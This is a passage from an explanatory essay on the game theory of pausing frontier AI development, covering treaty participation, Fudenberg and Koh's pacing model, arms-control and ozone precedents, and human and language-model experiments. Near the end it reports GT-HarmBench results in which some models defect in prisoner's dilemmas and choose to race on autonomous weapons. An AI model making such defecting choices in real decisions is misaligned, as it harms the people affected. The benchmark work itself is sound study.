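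### How many parties can build frontier AI?

Barrett's model treats all countries as alike, but real countries differ enormously in what they can build. The United States and China together outspend all others on AI, according to the British think tank Chatham House. For a pause, only the parties able to break it matter. If there are three, with the payoffs in the first example, the stable treaty includes them all. If there are only two and both gain from joint restraint, a treaty between them is always stable in Barrett's model, because the treaty ends if either one leaves. Judged by the number of parties needed, pausing AI should be much easier than stopping climate change.

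Agreement looks harder if the parties are companies. If five American and two Chinese developers faced the same incentives as the ten countries, three would hold back and four would race. But a government can bind all the developers on its territory by law, a remedy that states lack. If both governments did this, the number of parties would fall from seven to two. Where competition law allows it, companies can also sign contracts with one another that a court will enforce.

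The model is too optimistic in assuming that an outsider merely fails to contribute. An AI developer that races may overtake everyone else and cancel the benefit of their restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement while some weaker developers stay out, and considers what happens if one of those developers gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. A government may be more willing to sign a treaty that it can leave before an outsider catches up. But its partners would also get only four months' warning if it left for some other reason.

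The number of capable parties probably won't stay small. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. In six years it would need fewer than 16, the most their proposed treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the number of chips.

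Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, also increase the number of people whose participation matters. People who could never afford to train such a model can adapt it, remove its safeguards or use it to help with their own AI research, and no treaty can recall the copies. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much computation to train as Scher and colleagues would allow.

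Whose participation an agreement needs depends on what it is meant to prevent. A ban on training larger models still needs only the parties with enough chips, although cheap open models that are good at AI research will increase their number. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals would need the cooperation of everyone who can run a model with that ability, which is impossible once a cheap one is public. So the few developers at the frontier would have to agree in advance not to publish models above a certain level of danger. This agreement would need few members, but it would have to cover each level of danger before any open model reached it.

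### Getting others to join

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, under which they bind nobody until a certain number of countries have ratified them. This helps most in a stag hunt, where each party would hold back if it trusted the others to. The clause lets a government commit without the risk of being bound alone, though it still has to trust the others to keep their promises.

The clause is less effective against free riding. Suppose the ten countries write a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. Any country that refuses would get 0 instead of 7.5, so all should sign. But if one refuses, the other nine could get 6.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. The country that refused would then get 9. With these payoffs, the parties would stick to the clause only if it set a minimum of three. Barrett notes that most treaties have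 more members than their clauses require, and suggests that the clauses usually serve to coordinate countries that were willing to join.

For frontier AI, the clause could count computing capacity instead of countries. By The Korea Times' rough figures, the United States and China could together meet a minimum of 90 percent of world capacity, and no group of countries could meet it without both of them. Each would then have a veto, which it could use to hold out for better terms.

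Rewards for members directly reduce the incentive to free ride. In the example, a country that joins always loses 1.5 more than it gains from its own restraint. A members-only benefit worth more than 1.5 would therefore bring in all ten countries. Trade can provide such a benefit, as it did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The protocol's trade sanctions applied only once a quorum of countries had signed, according to Anomaly, and they hurt outsiders more as membership grew.

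Access to AI chips could play the same role, since very few companies make them. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on countries outside their treaty and access to AI infrastructure for members. But a country rewarded with thousands of chips could later use them to break the agreement. Access to data centres in another country would be a safer reward because the host can withdraw it, but that also makes it less valuable to the recipient.

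### A small club or everyone?

Supporters of starting with a small club can point out that only a few parties have anything to give up. Each additional party with a say brings its own demands and makes the terms harder to change, and terms on AI may have to change often. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China initially run the treaty through a two-member council, which could expand later, while as many countries as possible join the treaty. Larger gatherings have often failed to get the leading AI countries to agree. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

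The countries left out would share in any disaster but have no say in preventing it. They also have reason to suspect the club's motives, since a ban on training larger models would leave its founders permanently ahead. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) recalled that India has argued for years that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. Telling poor countries that safe AI will one day make everyone rich doesn't help, because, as Blomquist and colleagues argue, countries with no part in developing AI or writing its rules may miss the benefits now and have no influence later. Climate negotiators answered a similar objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

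Inviting countries to join an agreement may not be enough to get them to sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty with 16 signatories. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that none of the five had signed it by July 2025.

The excluded countries can also argue that the club needs their help. Developers can move to places with laxer rules, so the club needs the cooperation of any country that could host a large data centre. It may also need inspectors whom the United States and China trust more than they trust each other. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their computing budgets and experts, which would give them bargaining power and a role in checking compliance. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries called for common standards and perhaps a UN body to verify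 them, while the United States and China preferred to talk to each other.

The case for the club is stronger for a pause of a year or two, because hardly anyone outside the club could break the pause. But if a pause is meant to last for decades and the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the club will have to win over dozens of countries it could once ignore. These countries will ask for more as they get closer to the frontier, so the club would do better to offer them chips and a say in the rules early. They also have a reason to bargain early. The Tribune urges India to press for its own definitions of an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two leading powers settle them.

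## When would rivals slow down without anyone to force them?

The countries in Barrett's treaty, like the rivals in the payoff tables, choose only once. A real AI race lasts for years, so a developer can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Whether rivals can restrain one another this way depends mainly on how dangerous the race is and how soon each can see what the other is doing.

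### Trading safety for speed

Early models of AI races gave developers a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care builds AI first. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and somewhere in between if a rival wins safely, depending on how much the teams dislike one another.

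The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. Suppose each of two teams thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own skill, both take full care and there is no risk. If each knows only its own skill, the risk of disaster is 33 percent. If each knows both teams' skills, the risk is 42 percent.

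A team that knows it is unskilled has to take less care to have a chance of winning. When two teams know each other's skill as well as their own, the weaker team takes no care at all because it has nothing to lose, and the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead allows. Two evenly matched teams therefore take almost none. Adding teams usually makes things worse. When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, two teams run no risk, but five run a 60 percent risk.

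In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their main example, being able to see one another's capabilities makes states safer when m is below about 6 and less safe when it is above that. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning.

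The result changes with m because openness has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps a state less, and close rivals who can see how close they are become careful again sooner than rivals who have to guess.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of guessing a rival's strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he didn't show the Americans how many he had. The United States thought it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This example fits the model but can't be used to test it, since nobody knows how many missiles the Americans would have built if they had known the Soviet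 total.

Both models are about knowing a rival's capabilities, and neither lets rivals respond to each other's actions. Learning that a competitor is close behind may be a reason to hurry, but seeing it slow down may be a reason to slow down too. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled competition over time and found that rivals can sometimes avoid a race through a pact that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader sharing other discoveries.

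### A race against a safety threshold

The model closest to the current debate comes from two economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they asked when companies that care only about profit would pace themselves, as Amodei wants, without government intervention.

Their model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a fixed rate g, which is lower than a firm's top speed. Disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but it can happen at any moment while that firm is above it. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, never falls as the leading firm gets further above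 the threshold, and it may rise. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because the AI systems that firms have already built stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at a rate of exp(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. If it races while its rival stands still, its profits grow at rate α. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β, because each firm's progress takes business from the other. The firms discount future profits at rate r, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

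A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader waits if waiting is better for it than racing on.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the changing hazard. Two cutoffs determine how the firms behave.

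The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). Two firms that race instead of pacing move faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they also accept the hazard. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. A leader that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's effect on the leader's profits, β, is not in the cutoff because the rival makes the same progress either way. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, the leader is better off slowing down for a while, even if the rival never slows down.

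In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. Their formulas give the payoffs below, as multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit. In the last two rows, the leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms start level at the threshold and pace forever | 0.4000 |
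| Both firms race forever | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows down; its rival catches up and keeps racing | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down; its rival catches up and then paces | 0.3699 |

When both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so with a discount rate of 3 each firm gets 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. When both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the firms face a hazard of 0.9, so each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. A leader that races also gets 0.3448, because it keeps its lead.

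If the leader slows to half speed instead, its rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay level until then, because its own progress adds exactly as much as its rival's progress takes away. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. It has lost its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing all along.

The leader loses only about 0.005 if the attempt fails and gains 0.025 if it succeeds. It should therefore try slowing down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will also slow down once they are level. The stag hunt discussed earlier, in which each party chose only once, required 87 percent confidence. The leader needs much less confidence here because it sees immediately if its rival keeps racing, and can start racing again.

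### Low, middling and high danger

Suppose the effective hazard is only 0.3. Joint racing is then worth 0.435 to each firm, while joint pacing is still worth 0.4, so the firms gain nothing by pacing together. Better communication or monitoring would not end this deadlock. The public may still gain a great deal from a slowdown, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

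Between 0.5 and 1, the firms have a true coordination problem, because they can settle into an equilibrium where both race or one where both pace. Both prefer the one where they pace, but if each expects the other to race, neither slows down.

If the effective hazard is 1.2, a leader gets a payoff of 0.3125 when both firms race. It gets 0.3219 by slowing down, even if its rival catches up and keeps racing, so it benefits from slowing down even if it doesn't trust its rival to do the same. A laggard that slows down falls further behind without making anyone safer, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm.

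This applies to firms that start at the threshold. Firms already far above it may keep racing even if the hazard is high, because a pause would mean a long wait during which profits don't grow and the danger continues. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, two firms that have raced past it for more than about 0.12 units of time will not pause. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to their distance above the threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, they would still pause after racing for a full unit of time, but by then there would be an 80 percent chance that disaster had already struck. So rivals that would have paced from the start may refuse to pause later, even though their preferences haven't changed.

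### Threats and hidden progress

Rivals can also use a trigger strategy, holding back as long as the other does and racing if it doesn't. The harshest version, the grim trigger, is to race forever after a single breach. Suppose two rivals using the grim trigger play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year. A rival that breaks the truce gets 7.2 instead of 5 in the first year, and 4 instead of 5 in every year after that. The truce holds if each year's payoff counts for at least 69 percent as much as the previous year's. Racing every year is still an equilibrium too, so repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

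In the basic model of pacing, a firm that cheats does not get even one year of racing alone, because its rival sees the breach and responds at once. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms like pacing together at least as much as racing together. The threat of permanent racing is credible because neither firm gains by slowing down alone once both are racing. The firms in the model never misread one another, but in reality a single false report of cheating could start a permanent race, because a grim trigger does not allow a return to pacing.

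Firms can also hide their progress in unreleased AI systems. In another version of the model, each new system stays secret for a fixed time L. The firm then deploys it, the rival sees it, and it starts to earn money and add to the danger. A firm that breaks a truce can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L that it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

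L\* is the longest lag at which pacing can survive. At that lag, this head start makes cheating exactly as profitable as pacing. With the earlier numbers and a constant hazard, L\* depends on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If a unit of time is a year, firms facing a hazard of 0.9 can sustain pacing as long as each learns of the other's progress within about seven months. This figure isn't a forecast, since it assumes, among other things, that a firm that races while its rival stands still multiplies its profits sevenfold in a year. The pattern is more important than the figure. Just above the lower cutoff, even a short delay prevents firms from sustaining pacing that both want. When the danger is greater, a head start is worth less, because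 a disaster will probably cut short the profits from it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research. Their analysis leaves out much of what happens inside an AI company because it assumes that hidden AI models bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. If a company used a hidden model to speed up its research, it would gain a bigger head start and L\* would be shorter. If a hidden model could cause a disaster before deployment, cheating would be less attractive and L\* would be longer.

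It also matters whether a firm that stops can start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that it can't. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop by the time the technology reaches a certain level. A firm that has stopped for good can't overtake its rival later, so the rival can safely stop too. A temporary pause gives less reassurance. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium even when stopping is permanent.

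The same paper considers firms that suspect their rival will never stop, in a setting so dangerous that each would prefer to stop at once if the other did. With little trust, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster.

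Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, came to the much gloomier conclusion that in a race where the first to deploy AGI takes everything, the prospect of a greater catastrophe would not deter anyone. Suppose deployment has a 40 percent chance of ruining both sides equally, whoever does it. If a safe win is worth 10 and a safe loss nothing, going first is worth 6 more than going second. A worse disaster would not change that difference, because the risk is the same whether a side goes first or second.

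This reasoning holds only if someone is going to deploy anyway. If one side's restraint could lead the other to hold back, each side's choice would affect the risk, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan's argument is therefore strongest near the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and there is no time to respond, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to one another throughout.

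### If the assumptions fail

In the pacing model, safety advances at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and a leader would slow down even without trusting its rival. If g were only 0.05, the lower cutoff would be 0.95, and both firms would prefer to race at the same hazard. Funding safety research might therefore encourage cooperation more than another round of talks would. But researchers may need more capable models to make progress on safety, so slowing AI development could also slow safety progress.

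In the model, both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. In practice, one developer may think a model is safe to build while its rival thinks it is far too dangerous. If the first developer builds it in good faith, the second will think it is cheating. Under a grim trigger, the second would then stop holding back permanently, and a scientific disagreement would have started a race.

The model has only two firms. A third firm that never slowed down could cancel the benefit of the others' restraint, unless it were so far behind that safety caught up first. An outsider to a treaty could have the same effect.

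### How people and language models choose

These models assume that firms calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company competing with one other player.

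In every round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, in addition to the 0.6 to 2.4 points earned each round. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

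Players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that players would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. The group with a maximum of 10 percent, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. A separate gambling task that measured each player's willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices.

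The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 7 percent if the maximum is 60 percent and 10 percent if it is 90 percent. Because a tiny lead earns such a large reward, the race is highly decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense.

A rival's previous choice predicted players' choices better. In a simple analysis, players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. This resembles a forgiving trigger strategy, in which a player returns to safety when the rival does. However, the researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence. When they used the type of model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless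 than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The effect in the paper's title is even less certain. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players had chosen safely. The effect was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first choice. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

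The experiment also differs from an AI race in that an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. Shared danger is what leads rivals to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the players faced none. The results suggest that people may act recklessly when their rivals do, but the experiment didn't test whether people would slow down together if they faced the same disaster.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested how AI systems themselves choose in such games. It gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI, each built on one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model plays a defence minister who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself and chose only once per scenario.

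The models reached the best joint outcome in 61 percent of cases. They did so in 77 percent of games of chicken, 57 percent of stag hunts and 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The stag hunt failures are more striking because neither side in that game could have gained by breaking the truce.

Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2 percent. In stag hunts, Gemini 3 Flash reached the best outcome 85 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 31 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's systems would choose.

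The models' choices also depended on how a scenario was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the best joint choice about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. Given only the numbers, the models nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that asked a language model whether to race might therefore get a different answer if it described the situation in a payoff table rather than in words.

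Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that they had help, such as a contract or a trusted mediator who privately advised both sides. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points, and in the game of chicken they increased crashes from 6 to 38 percent, because models that read that the other driver would swerve often drove straight on.

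## How can missing coordination be told from missing capability?

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold lies, can slow down whenever they like, and sooner or later see what the other has done. Real companies and governments may lack all of this. If an agreement fails, it can be hard to tell whether the parties distrusted one another or had no means of keeping it, and the remedies are different. Four questions help to separate the possibilities:

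1. If the party were certain that all the others would comply, would it want to comply too?
2. Could it comply?
3. Could the others tell whether it was complying?
4. Would everyone mean the same thing by compliance?

Each party and each proposed agreement needs its own answers. A company willing to match a rival's 60-day wait may refuse a ten-year pause.

### Reading the answers

| Situation | Diagnosis | What would help |
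|---|---|---|
| The party would not want to comply even if all the others did | Incentive problem | Penalties, payments or different terms |
| It wants to comply but can't | Missing capability | Money, staff, new laws or more time |
| It wants to comply and can, but the others can't tell whether it has | Missing capability, which causes missing coordination | Monitoring |
| Nobody knows how to define compliance | Missing capability | Research |
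| Several definitions would work, but the parties haven't settled on one | Missing coordination | Negotiation |
| All four answers are yes, but each party doubts that the others will join | Missing coordination | Assurances, such as a minimum-participation clause |

If the answer to the first question is no, a second question is whether the party would accept a penalty for cheating if its rivals faced the same one. The answer distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma, where the party would accept the penalty, from a deadlock, where it would refuse.

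Lack of verification is both a missing capability and a coordination problem, because the first causes the second. In the stag hunt discussed earlier, each rival had to be 87 percent sure of the other's restraint before it would hold back. Suppose a government is only 70 percent sure, so it plans to race. It then gains inspections that catch a racing rival 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, its confidence rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92 percent, and it holds back. If they caught only half of all violations, a clean report would raise its confidence to 82 percent, and it would still race. Inspections would have to catch about 64 percent of violations to change its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, even inspections this good would help only if cheats faced a penalty when caught.

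Sometimes a party could prove its compliance but refuses because inspectors would learn too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider this the main obstacle to arms control, since monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreement easier, because it may also help rivals gain a military advantage. If a government would accept an inspection that revealed only its compliance, the parties lack a discreet enough method, but if it would refuse even that, it probably has an incentive problem.

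Governments' stated motives are poor evidence, because a government that dislikes an agreement can always blame difficulties with verification. We can learn more from how a government acts once the obstacle it cited is gone.

### Why parties break treaties

Scholars disagree about which of these problems is most common in treaties already in force. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, and traced most apparent breaches to ambiguity, limited capacity and time lags.

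Their example of ambiguity is a treaty on missile defence that allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted this was a breach.

Capacity matters most when a government has promised to change other people's behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments conduct such tests. One that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent needs laws, regulators and money to change what power companies and drivers do. Likewise, a government can stop its own military AI project more easily than it can make every AI company on its territory report incidents. Changing other people's behaviour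 also takes time, so many members may miss a treaty's targets in the early years even if they are all trying to meet them.

Chayes and Chayes preferred better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing to coercion, which they would use only in flagrant cases. They also thought that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. That standard is reasonable for pollution but less so for a pause in AI development, which a single company could ruin.

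Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. They imagined school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes, because they have switched to easier pieces. A school board member who overlooks the switch concludes that rehearsals are useless. Governments also choose their treaties, and they avoid ones they expect someone to break.

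Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. They argue that deep treaties need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If the punishment for cheating lasts two periods, the countries can sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

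The two sides explained the same success differently. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but compliance was hard to check, and Downs and colleagues cite discharges of three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, regulators required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water so that it would not mix with oil. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance was close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credited a rule that was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are plausible, and detention would have done little without a violation that officials could see.

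### How to read a weak AI agreement

Suppose the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 operates for two years. Each side reports a few minor incidents, some months late. Chayes and Chayes would probably suspect that the governments had never agreed on what an incident was, or lacked an office able to collect reports. They would also see the channel as a possible first step. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research, but two years later its members agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the layer, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out.

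If two governments complied perfectly with a reporting agreement, Downs and colleagues would ask whether either had reported anything it would otherwise have kept secret. If neither had, their compliance would be no reason to expect them to keep a promise to slow down AI development. They might have chosen a weak agreement because neither was willing to enforce a stronger one.

The missing reports would help show who was right. If they mostly concerned borderline cases, and arrived once the governments had agreed on a definition and hired staff, that would support Chayes and Chayes. It would also support them if the countries later made more demanding promises and kept them without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues would have the better explanation if the reports concerned each side's most advanced systems and were still missing after the definition was clear.

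Downs and colleagues proposed a similar test for treaties in general. If enforcement is unimportant, there should be many cases where states changed course sharply without it. They found few, and noted that trade rules acquired stronger penalties as they became more demanding. They also found breaches that had little to do with capacity, such as a Japanese cruiser built 20 percent larger than announced during the period of the Washington Naval Treaty. But they admitted that the nuclear and conventional arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were hard to classify. The cuts were large and the treaties had no enforcement provisions, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

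Downs and colleagues' argument about depth applies mainly to agreements that tempt the parties to cheat. A pause would be a very deep agreement, but rivals in a stag hunt would need assurance more than penalties. Downs and colleagues allow for this, saying that deep cooperation can last without much enforcement if the incentive to defect shrinks. So how much enforcement an AI agreement needs depends both on its depth and on whether the parties would want to keep it if they trusted one another.

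### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests after years of dispute over inspections. Countries could detect a test in the air from its fallout and its sound and radio waves, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. When experts from both sides met in 1958 to design a monitoring network, they had only one contained underground test to learn from. Seismologists later estimated the depth of a 1961 American test at about 130 kilometres, when it was really about 350 metres. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the explosion would have been classed as an earthquake based on that estimate.

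The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites in person. They reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The two governments also disagreed about what the American negotiator had offered. He said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, while the Soviets had understood two to four. No interpreter had been present, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ruled out all inspections because he thought they would help spies. The negotiators turned to a ban that did not cover underground tests and finished it in ten days.

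Each government could stop its own nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the others could tell if it kept testing. Everyone also knew what a nuclear explosion was. Even so, the Soviet Union had rejected such a ban in 1961 and 1962. Detection in the air had not been the obstacle, so Soviet leaders' aims probably changed in 1963. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, mention that both superpowers were eager to ease tensions after the Cuban missile crisis, and that the public feared fallout.

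Underground testing involved both a missing capability and an incentive problem, and the incentive problem lasted longer. Richards and Zavales found that seismology had reached the standard the Americans wanted by the late 1960s, yet countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks. The treaty also owed its support in Washington partly to continued testing. According to Kimball and Boese, President Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous underground programme. The incentive problem may have been weaker in 1963, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both seemed to favour a complete ban, than after years of underground testing had given each country a programme to protect.

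An earlier, informal pause is closer to what some people now propose for AI. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 without any inspection system, and none of them carried out a full-scale test for almost three years. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later. It had evidently been preparing for some time. The American weapons laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable in case it looked like preparation, but the United States managed a small underground test within two weeks. An AI company could likewise observe a pause on training while assembling chips and data for when it ended.

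The partial ban also suggests how a treaty could move an AI race out of sight. Public releases of AI models are easy to see, as atmospheric tests were, but companies can train and use models internally without outsiders knowing much about it. If an agreement covered only releases, developers could keep racing in private. Public pressure might also fade, as Kimball and Boese think it did after 1963, when the test ban had removed the most visible part of the arms race.

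But a nuclear test is a single event carried out by a government, and the line between testing and not testing is clear. AI development is continuous and mostly done by private companies. They would lose income if they stopped, whereas governments earned nothing from exploding bombs.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first, its members agreed to halve their consumption from 1986 levels. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000 and gave developing countries ten more years.

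Rich countries had good reason to comply if others did, because ozone loss causes skin cancer and chemical companies were developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. For poorer countries trying to make refrigerators affordable, the substitutes were an added expense. China and India stayed out until the members created a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they soon did. The trade restrictions on outsiders gave them another reason to join.

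The fund dealt with missing capability as well as incentives. Members had to report their CFC consumption every year, but according to Chayes and Chayes, four years after the signing only about half had reported fully. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help, so punishing them would have been pointless.

Compliance had a fairly clear meaning, since countries could count tonnes of each chemical. Scientists could also check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

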